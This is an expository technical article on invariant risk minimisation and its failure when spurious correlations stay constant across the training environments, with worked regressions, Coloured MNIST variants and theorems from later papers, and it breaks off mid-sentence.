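# Invariant risk minimisation when spurious features do not vary across the training environments

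## How invariant risk minimisation works and what it assumes

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method of training predictive models so that they keep working when conditions change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) for data that come from several sources, such as different places, times or measuring conditions. A model trained with IRM should rely only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. The method assumes that a relation that holds in every training source will probably hold in new ones. However, a misleading feature may also have the same relation to the label in every training source, in which case IRM's criterion does not exclude it.

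In the standard example, a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so the network can do well in training by labelling green pictures as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined pictures from two countries, with the cows on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. This difference shows that the link between grass and cows is strong but unstable, while the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries. If the cows were always on grass and the camels never were in every country sampled, grass would also predict "cow" equally well in each, and the data would give no reason to trust it less than shape. A model trained with IRM can then still mistake the cow on the beach for a camel.

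### Environments and worst-case risk

An *environment* is a data source or condition with its own probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ are a subset of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, the set of all environments in which the model must work. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$.

Ordinary training pools the data and minimises the average error, a procedure with the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It uses any correlation that lowers the average. The aim of IRM is different, namely a low value of the worst-case risk

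$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". Nobody can compute this maximum, since most of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is unseen. Minimising the worst error over the training environments instead looks like a natural substitute, but Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. It is close kin to ERM with other weights, and it picks up the same correlations.

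Some restriction on $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is unavoidable. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that if any environment is allowed at test time, every binary classifier has 100% error in some environment, because the labels there can all be the opposite of its outputs. IRM restricts $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ by assuming that some relation between input and label stays fixed throughout it.

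### What the constraint requires

IRM splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective is

$$\min_{w, \Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

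Without the condition on the right, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The condition requires the same classifier to be optimal in every training environment, given the features it receives.

For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best prediction from a feature value $h$ is the expected label among inputs with that value. So one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if

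$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of training environments and every $h$ that occurs in both. If $\Phi$ reports only whether a picture is green, the share of cows among the green pictures has to be the same in each country.

A representation that discards all information about the input can also satisfy the constraint if the average label is the same in every environment. Minimising the sum of risks excludes such useless solutions by selecting the representation with the lowest training error among those that meet the constraint. This becomes harmful when a spurious feature also meets the constraint, because adding the feature lowers the training error and the optimum therefore includes it.

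### A regression in which the cause is stable and the effect is not

Arjovsky and colleagues state the theory using a *structural equation model*, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, which produces a new environment. They count an intervention as valid if it creates no causal loop, leaves the expected label given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the noise in the label within a finite range. $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is the set of environments that valid interventions can produce.

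Their first example has three equations:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0, 1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Least-squares regression of $Y$ on either variable, or on both, gives these weights:

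| Regression | Formula | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $X_1$ alone | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| On $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| On both: weight of $X_1$ | $1/(\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| On both: weight of $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, has a constant weight across environments, but it predicts far worse in training. Its mean squared error is 10 or 20, depending on the environment, while using both variables brings the error below 1 because $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with a little noise. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments therefore puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and 1/16 on $X_1$. If an intervention in a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million, whatever $Y$ is, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ does as well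 as before.

Two other families of methods fail on this example. Methods that require features to have the same distribution in every environment would reject $X_1$, because its spread changes with $\sigma^2$. Invariant causal prediction, the statistical method from which IRM descends, requires a regression whose errors have the same distribution in every environment, and here the noise in $Y$ changes. IRM allows both distributions to vary and requires only that the expected label, given the features, stay the same across environments.

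### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, because checking any candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. A few steps turn it into IRMv1, the version people use in practice.

The starting point is to swap the hard constraint for a penalty, and minimise $\sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$, where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For a linear $w$ and squared error, the optimal classifier has a closed form:

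$$w^e = \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y].$$

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and $w^e$, and it behaves badly. Take the regression above with the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through. As $c$ shrinks, least squares compensates with an ever larger weight on the second coordinate, $\sigma^2/((\sigma^2+1)c)$. The distance from the desired classifier $(1, 0)$ explodes just short of $c = 0$, the one place where it ought to vanish. Multiplying through by the matrix gets rid of the inverse:

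$$\mathbb{D}_{lin} = \left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] \right\|^2.$$

This quantity is smooth, and it is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal in $e$.

Halving $\Phi$ and doubling $w$ leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so repeating this drives the penalty towards zero without improving the predictor. Fixing $w$ in advance prevents this and loses no generality, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the fixed classifier can be the number 1. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and the penalty reduces to $(\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\,\Phi])^2$.

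The expression inside the square is a derivative. Write the risk as $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(w\Phi - Y)^2]$, differentiate with respect to $w$, set $w = 1$, and it appears. Since a gradient of this kind exists for other differentiable convex losses too, including cross-entropy, the recipe extends beyond squared error:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2. \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

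Training never changes $w$. Its gradient shows whether multiplying all of the model's outputs by slightly more or slightly less than 1 would lower the error in environment $e$. With $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM again. (The penalty has flaws of its own, since it can be zero for predictors that break the original constraint.)

In the regression example, the gradient for the ERM predictor, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, is $15(15 - \sigma^2)/256$. That is +0.29 in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, where the outputs are too large, and −0.29 in the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$, where they are too small. The two cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops at this predictor. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so the penalty is positive for the ERM predictor and zero for the rule $\hat Y = X_1$.

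If the noise in $Y$ instead has variance 15 in both training environments, and only the spread of $X_1$ differs between them, the best regression on both variables has weights 1/16 and 15/16 in each environment. Its gradient is zero in each, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. Its mean squared error is 15/16, compared with 15 for the regression on the cause, $X_1$, alone. The regression on both variables therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective for every value of $\lambda$.

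### Coloured MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues first gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label, so even perfect reading of the shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time. They coloured digits with final label 1 red and those with final label 0 green, but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape in the two training environments, where it agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of images, but it agrees in only 10% of test images.

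In the original 2019 experiments, a small network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% at test, far below chance. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and works out the ideal solutions under squared error, with labels of +1 and −1. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the ERM predictor outputs about −0.31, so its sign follows the colour. The IRM predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5 depending only on shape. With the colours reversed, as they are at test, ERM gets 90% of the signs wrong and has a loss of 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always predicting zero. The IRM predictor's loss stays at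 0.375, the same as in training.

The IRM settings behind the 66.9% were chosen partly using test data. They came from a random search, over 50 trials according to *Fishr* (2021), a later paper that reuses them. Kamath and colleagues point out that the search picked the settings whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. ERM's settings were not tuned on test data. Later results were less favourable to IRM, and in *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of its four inventors, calls the evidence for IRM as a superior alternative to ERM "limited".

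### The assumption underneath

Invariant risk minimisation can reject colour in Coloured MNIST because the colour flip rate differs between the two training environments (0.2 and 0.1). If both had used a rate of 0.15, colour would have predicted the label better than digit shape, and equally well in both environments.

Following Ahuja and colleagues, an *invariant feature* carries information about the label, and the expected label given that feature is the same across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes somewhere in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. The word "spurious" is a little loose, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids it because a feature caused by the label, like $X_2$ above, has a real connection to the label. IRM's use of the term requires only that this connection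 can change.

A *pseudo-invariant feature* is a spurious feature, or a function of several, whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. The term comes from *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which uses the example of recognising bears. A bear's outline is reliable everywhere, while its fur colour may be equally reliable in all the training pictures but misleading elsewhere.

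Pseudo-invariant features differ from invariant ones only in environments that the training data leave out. IRM's constraint covers $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ but its goal concerns $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, so the method depends on the assumption that spurious relations vary detectably across the training environments. Kamath and colleagues call the step from $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ to $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ an implicit premise of the framework. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) controlled the spurious variation directly in text classification, by planting misleading words whose reliability differed between two training environments by a chosen gap. Small gaps were often enough for IRM to begin discarding the words. When the gap is zero, the two environments are statistically identical and IRM reduces to ERM.

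Having several environments does not guarantee that the assumption holds. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution. But splitting the data on an arbitrary variable may destroy the invariance the method needs. Lopez-Paz still describes the lack of a general way to choose environments as a central obstacle.

IRM can fail here in three ways. The simplest is that a spurious correlation stays constant across the training data, as when every cow is pictured on grass. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) describe this as a failure to expose variation in the correlation, which means a predictor can satisfy IRM's constraint while still depending on the correlation.

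A combination of spurious features can also stay constant across environments even when each feature visibly varies. Grass and sky might each predict cows better in some countries than in others, while some weighted sum of the two predicts them equally well in all. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in a linear model IRM relies on such combinations unless there are more environments than features that vary. The original guarantee for linear IRM excludes such combinations by assuming that the environments differ in enough independent directions, a condition called linear general position.

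In some classification tasks, variation in the spurious features across training environments does not help at all. If shape alone fully determines the label, a classifier can also give the background a weight too small to change any training prediction, and still make no mistakes in any training environment. This classifier is optimal in every training environment and so meets the constraint, as do countless others with different weights on the background. Ahuja and colleagues constructed a two-variable task of this kind in which even infinitely many training environments do not determine which of these classifiers to choose.

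## Theory: a spurious correlation that is the same in every training environment

A spurious feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment is a problem for IRM and every other method that learns only from the training data.

### Two processes, one dataset

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, describe two ways of producing a binary label $Y$ and two binary features. In the first process, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ with an average probability of 0.85. In the second, $X_2$ is the coin flip, $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85, and $X_1$ equals $Y$ with an average probability of 0.75. So $X_1$ is the cause and $X_2$ the spurious feature in the first process, and the second swaps their roles. The pooled data are the same:

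| Which features match $Y$ | Probability under either process |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.0375 |

In the original example, the spurious feature's reliability in the two environments is 0.8 and 0.9 under the first process, and 0.8 and 0.7 under the second. The two processes are indistinguishable in pooled data, but environment labels separate them because only the spurious feature's reliability changes between environments. Lin and colleagues tested this on images, with digit shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. With environment labels, IRM reached 66.4% test accuracy when shape was the invariant feature and 84.7% when colour was, compared with ideal values of 75% and 85%.

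Now suppose the spurious feature has its average reliability in both environments. Each environment then has exactly the distribution in the table, whichever process produced it, so environment labels and more data no longer help to tell the processes apart. A learning algorithm receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same predictor. If that predictor follows $X_1$, it is 75% accurate in every environment of the first process. Under the second process, its accuracy drops to 10% in a test environment where $X_1$ matches the label 10% of the time. A predictor that follows $X_2$ has the same problem under the first process.

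Combining the two features does not help either. If the spurious feature can match the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time at test, no rule based on $X_1$ and $X_2$ guarantees more than 50% accuracy under both processes. The proof uses a mixture of three test environments, with 45% of the examples from the first process with $X_2$ always wrong, a third from the second process with $X_1$ always wrong, and the remaining 21⅔% from the first process with $X_2$ always right. In this mixture, every combination of feature values occurs equally often with each label. Every rule therefore gets exactly half of the mixture right, so it cannot get more than half right in all three environments.

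Econometricians call such processes *observationally equivalent*. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use this idea to ask how well any method could possibly do. They work with a linear model, which for a single input is

$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^\star X + \xi.$$

Here $A$ is a shift whose distribution depends on the environment, and the spurious part of the relation comes from correlation between the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$. Without a shift, regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives the slope $\beta^\star + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\xi)/\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. If no training environment shifts $X$, the data determine this sum but not its two terms. The test error depends on $\beta^\star$ separately, because a shift with mean square $M$ adds $M(\beta^\star - \beta)^2$ to the squared error of a predictor with slope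 $\beta$.

Kostin and colleagues score a predictor by its highest error over all the models that fit the training data and all the shifts that might occur at test time. They proved that existing robustness methods do not reach the lowest score any algorithm could achieve when the training data leave the true model partly undetermined. On real gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as the share of test data from unseen environments grew.

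Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that the IRM optimum minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions, without assuming a linear model. Three are fairly technical: the training data must cover all values of the invariant features, the representation must have enough dimensions, and the distribution of the label given the invariant features must have a continuous density. The fourth is that a representation is invariant across the training environments exactly when it is invariant across all environments. A pseudo-invariant feature violates this fourth condition. Toyota and Fukumizu say that the condition does not hold in general, and that nobody has yet worked out what would ensure it in a setting as broad as theirs.

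### Falsity exposure

Chen and colleagues give a precise version of the requirement that spurious correlations vary. They study groups that an algorithm infers from a single dataset and then treats as environments. Let $X_{inv}$ be the invariant features, $X_{sp}$ the spurious ones and $g, g'$ any two groups. *Falsity exposure* holds if, for every function $h$ of the spurious features,

$$P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g) = P(Y \mid h(X_{sp}), g') \ \text{ for all } g, g' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(Y \mid h(X_{sp})) = P(Y).$$

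The condition requires that any quantity computed from the spurious features either predicts the label differently in at least two groups or does not predict it at all. It covers functions of the features as well as single features, because a combination of features can also have the same relationship to the label in every group.

If some $h$ violates the condition, the optimal solution is $P(Y \mid X_{inv}, h(X_{sp}))$, according to their Theorem 4.2. This classifier uses the invariant features and the unexposed function $h$ of the spurious ones, and it fails when the relation between the spurious features and the label shifts.

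The proof assumes that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label. For photographs of cows, this means that once we know the animal is a cow, its shape tells us nothing more about the background. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(Y \mid X_{inv}, h, g) \propto P(X_{inv} \mid Y)\; P(Y \mid h, g).$$

The first factor is the same in every group, because the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label. The second is the same because $h$ is unexposed. The prediction from $X_{inv}$ and $h$ together therefore satisfies the invariance constraint. It also has a lower cross-entropy than the prediction from $X_{inv}$ alone, since $h$ adds information about the label, so minimising the training error selects it. (The proof takes $h$ to be the richest unexposed function, of which all others are functions.)

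The calculation also holds for environments specified in advance, provided that the distribution of the invariant features given the label is the same in each, as it is in Coloured MNIST. The theorem does not apply where the independence assumption fails, for instance because brown cows graze on different land from black ones. Falsity exposure is also not sufficient by itself, and Chen and colleagues pair it with a second criterion, label balance, which requires every group to have the same proportion of each label.

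The paper then applies the condition to a common way of forming groups. A reference model predicts labels from the spurious features. The examples it predicts correctly form a majority group, and the rest form a minority group. This works if there is one spurious feature with two values, as in the original Coloured MNIST. Colour matches the label in every majority image and in no minority image, so the relation between colour and label varies about as much as it can between the groups.

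Proposition 4.5 shows that the split fails with two spurious features of unequal strength. Suppose that colour matches the label in 90% of images and a small patch in the corner matches it in 70%, and that the two are independent given the label. When colour and patch disagree, the reference model follows colour because it is more reliable. The majority group therefore contains exactly the images whose colour matches the label. Colour matches the label in all of the majority group and none of the minority group, but the patch matches it in 70% of images in both, so the optimal invariant classifier depends on the patch.

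This dependence may be mild. If digit shape matches the label 75% of the time, its odds of being right are 3 to 1, while the patch's are 7 to 3. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the digit's class are $3 \times 3/7 = 9/7$, so an ideal classifier would choose that class with 56% confidence. A change in the patch's reliability at test time would make the classifier's probabilities wrong without changing its decisions. An unexposed feature that is more reliable than the digit can change the decisions too.

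### Coloured MNIST with a constant colour correlation

A variant of Coloured MNIST shows how this happens. As before, digit shape matches the label in 75% of images. Colour now matches the label in 90% of images in each training environment. Each image also has a small black patch in the top left or bottom right corner, and the patch's position matches the label in 80% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second. Shape, colour and patch position are independent given the label.

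The patch position predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one environment and 70% in the other, so IRM drops the patch. Colour and shape, separately and jointly, have the same relation to the label in both environments. Among the representations that satisfy the constraint, the one that keeps both shape and colour has the lowest training error, so IRM keeps both.

Shape contributes odds of 3 to 1 and colour odds of 9 to 1. When they agree, the odds in favour of their shared class are 27 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the digit's class are $3 \times 1/9 = 1/3$, so the model chooses the class that colour indicates. The model therefore follows colour on every image. If the flip rate of colour rises to 0.9 at test, the results are as follows:

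| | Share of training images | Colour's class correct in training | Share of test images | Colour's class correct at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour agree | 70% | 96.4% | 30% | 25% |
| Digit and colour disagree | 30% | 75% | 70% | 3.6% |
| All images | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

A classifier that used the digit alone would be 75% accurate in both. The IRM model is also badly overconfident. On test images where digit and colour agree, it assigns 96.4% probability to a class that is correct only a quarter of the time.

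Removing the patch can even make IRM less accurate than ERM at test. IRM is correct to discard the patch as unstable, but the patch partly offsets colour, a stronger feature that IRM cannot identify as spurious. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments would use all three features. The patch is right 75% of the time in the pooled data, so its odds are 3 to 1, the same as the digit's. If digit and patch both point away from colour's class, the odds in favour of that class are $9 \times 1/3 \times 1/3 = 1$, a tie. If the flip rate of colour changes to 0.9 at test while the patch keeps its average reliability, ERM with a coin flip for ties would be 35% accurate, compared with 10% for IRM.

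Colour overrides the digit here only because it was more reliable in training. With a constant flip rate above 0.25, colour would still affect the model's probabilities, but the ideal IRM classifier would predict from the digit whenever the two disagreed.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction handles this ambiguity differently from IRM. The method, from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), is designed to find the direct causes of a variable $Y$ from data gathered under several conditions. For each subset of the input variables, it tests whether a single linear regression fits every environment, with the same coefficients and error distribution. Several subsets may pass, and the method returns only the variables common to all of them.

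Under this rule, if each test has a 5% error rate and the true set of causes satisfies the invariance assumption, then with at least 95% probability every variable that the method returns is a true cause. This is because the test rejects the true set at most 5% of the time. When the true set is not rejected, it is one of the passing subsets, so their intersection contains only true causes. The guarantee holds for any collection of environments, however uninformative. If the environments are all identical, the empty set passes, so the intersection is empty and the method returns nothing.

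Two examples show the contrast with IRM. The first is the previous section's regression of $Y$ on its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$, in the version where only the spread of $X_1$ differs between environments. The second applies the same intersection rule to digit, colour and patch in the digit task above.

| Example | Sets that pass | Intersection | IRM uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
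| Digits | The empty set, {digit}, {colour} and {digit, colour} | Nothing | Digit and colour |

In the regression, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies $X_1$ as a cause but does not rule out $X_2$ as one. The same data could come from a process in which $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and both affect $Y$, in which case the best predictor would use both. IRM's choice is right under that process but badly wrong under the original one. Peters and colleagues also report a range for each coefficient that combines the estimates from all the passing sets. This range shows the ambiguity, because with unlimited data the weight of $X_2$ in this example would be either 0 or 15/16.

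The method finds no causes in the digit task because the environments differ only in the patch, which is an effect of the label. Peters and colleagues note that interventions on effects of $Y$ show only that those variables are not causes of $Y$. They proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the method finds every cause if each variable other than $Y$ is intervened on separately, or if one environment changes the noise in all of these variables. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

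Invariant causal prediction's caution can limit its use for prediction. If it selects no variables, the best available forecast is the average label, and if it selects only some of the causes, they may not support an invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic regressions with ten causes and ten effects. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, which led to small errors on the weights of the effects and large errors on the weights of the causes. It also needs predefined variables, and the number of subsets to test grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it cannot work directly on pixels. IRM avoids these limits and always produces a predictor, but that predictor may rely on pseudo-invariant features.

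### Is a constant correlation spurious?

One might object that a correlation that holds in every observed environment is not spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, but we normally expect a correlation that has always held to continue. They argue similarly that if a falling apple and the planets obey the same equations, gravitation probably holds much more widely. In the digit example, colour's correlation with the label has been as constant as shape's, so it is unclear why we should rely on shape but not colour.

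Part of the disagreement is over what *spurious* means. In the older statistical sense, which the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) adopts, a correlation is spurious if two variables appear related only through coincidence or because a third variable influences both. This definition does not mention environments. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious in this sense. It is also very stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

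Few machine-learning papers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could count under several headings:

| Why the correlation is undesirable | Papers |
|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A human would not use it | 53 (18%) |
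| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, that it fails to generalise, is also the closest to IRM's use of the term. But Bell and Wang found that authors rarely specify which new data they have in mind. They cannot mean all possible data, because every correlation fails under some distribution and would therefore be spurious.

The best reply to the objection is that a correlation is spurious relative to a set of environments, which can include more than the training environments. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detection model that had learned to recognise a metal token on chest X-rays. Technicians put the token in slightly different places at different hospitals, so its position indicated how common the disease was at each one. That information is useful as long as the model is used in the same hospitals and their practices do not change,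 but it could be misleading at a new hospital. The training images would be the same in both cases, but the token's position would be spurious only if the model was meant for use elsewhere.

The same is true of colour in the digit example. Discarding colour lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% if the flip rate stays at 0.1, but relying on it is a serious mistake if the rate might rise to 0.9. So the objection is right that constancy in training counts in favour of a feature, and that calling it spurious requires a reason from outside the training data.

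Arjovsky and colleagues try to give such a reason using causality. They define the set of all environments through valid interventions, and this set includes even hypothetical conditions, such as a world in which someone has switched off the Sun. Colour is therefore spurious even if its flip rate never changes in practice, because an intervention could change it. This definition makes "spurious" an objective term, but applying it requires knowing the causal structure, which Bell and Wang point out is almost always unknown. It can also lead us to give up useful features to protect against situations that will never arise.

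*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, frames the issue as whether the chosen environments make the invariant predictor identifiable. In the digit example, a third environment with a different flip rate for colour would make it identifiable. Without such an environment, someone who knows how the images were made or where the model will be used has to decide to discard colour.

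## Theory: too few environments for the number of spurious features

A combination of spurious features can stay constant across the training environments while each feature varies. For example, suppose there are two spurious features and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, each feature is normally distributed with variance 1. The features' means are $y$ times (1, 2) in the first training environment and $y$ times (2, 1) in the second.

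For a feature with mean $ym$ and variance $v$, the best weight in a logistic classifier is $2m/v$. For the first feature alone, the best weight is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second. For the second feature alone, it is 4 and then 2. Neither feature satisfies IRM's constraint by itself, but their sum does. Projecting the pair onto the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which keeps the variance at 1, gives a mean of $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$ in both environments, so a weight of 4.24 is optimal in both.

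| Environment | Means of the two features | Mean of the projection | Best weight | Accuracy with weight 4.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | (1, 2) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 98.3% |
| Second training | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 4.24 | 98.3% |
| Possible third | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| Reversed | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | −4.24 | 1.7% |

Logistic regression on the pooled data gives each feature a weight of 3, equivalent to a weight of 4.24 on the projection. IRM and ERM therefore learn the same predictor here, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Given the label, the projection has the same distribution in both environments, so the training data provide no way to distinguish it from a truly invariant feature.

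A third training environment with means (1, 0) rules out the projection, because its best weight there is 1.41. No other direction can replace it, since none has the same mean in all three environments. But a third environment with means (3, 0) would not help, because the projection's mean there is again 2.12, even though both features' means have changed substantially.

### The threshold in the Gaussian model

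Rosenfeld and colleagues proved their result on such combinations in a model where the label is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The $d_c$ features in $z_c$ are invariant, because $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are spurious, and their mean and variance depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments but receives only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ mixes the features without losing information.

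Theorem 5.1 covers the case in which both $f$ and the representation $\Phi$ are linear. It has two parts:

- If $E > d_e$, and the environments avoid certain coincidences, every $\Phi$ that meets IRM's constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features completely.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some $\Phi$ that meets the constraint uses spurious features, and it has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

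It follows that the best invariant predictor is IRM's optimum if and only if $E > d_e$.

The proof of the second part generalises the two-mean example. It looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 such that

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, \tilde\mu \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ throughout. The mean along $p$ is then proportional to the variance, so the best weight, $2\tilde\mu$, is the same in every environment. This is a system of $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns, and it has a solution as long as the means are linearly independent. Given the label, the new feature is also independent of the invariant ones, so the argument used for falsity exposure applies: a classifier that uses both meets the constraint and has a lower training error.

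Each additional environment adds an equation. With $d_e + 1$ environments, a solution with non-zero $p$ requires a coincidence, such as one environment's mean being a weighted combination of the others with weights summing to 1. The mean (3, 0) above is an example, since it equals 2 × (2, 1) − (1, 2). Rosenfeld and colleagues note that these coincidences have probability zero if the environments' parameters come from a continuous distribution. Near-coincidences are more likely. If the mean were (2.9, 0), the best weight on the projection would be 4.10 instead of 4.24, a difference that could easily go undetected in a limited dataset.

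In a small experiment with three invariant and six spurious features, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained IRM five times with different environments. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and its accuracy also collapsed when the relation reversed. With seven or more, it was close to the best invariant predictor. This mostly matches the theorem, but IRM sometimes found the invariant solution with only six environments, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. Training was also unstable, and often fell back to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

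Some proposed replacements for IRM fail on the same construction. Risk extrapolation, for instance, penalises differences in error between environments. In the two-mean example, the misleading classifier has the same error in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

In a conference talk on these results, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that $E > d_e$ seems unachievable in practice. Nobody can count the spurious features of a photograph, but backgrounds, lighting, camera and framing could easily supply more than there are data sources. However, the theorem assumes that the spurious means vary in as many independent directions as there are environments. If a single background condition made all the spurious features vary together, fewer environments might be enough to expose them.

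### A predictor that uses only spurious features

The second part of Theorem 5.1 would matter little if IRM's optimum used only a trace of the spurious features. Theorem 5.3 shows that the trace can be large. When $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, there is a predictor that meets IRM's constraint, ignores the invariant features altogether, and still makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where

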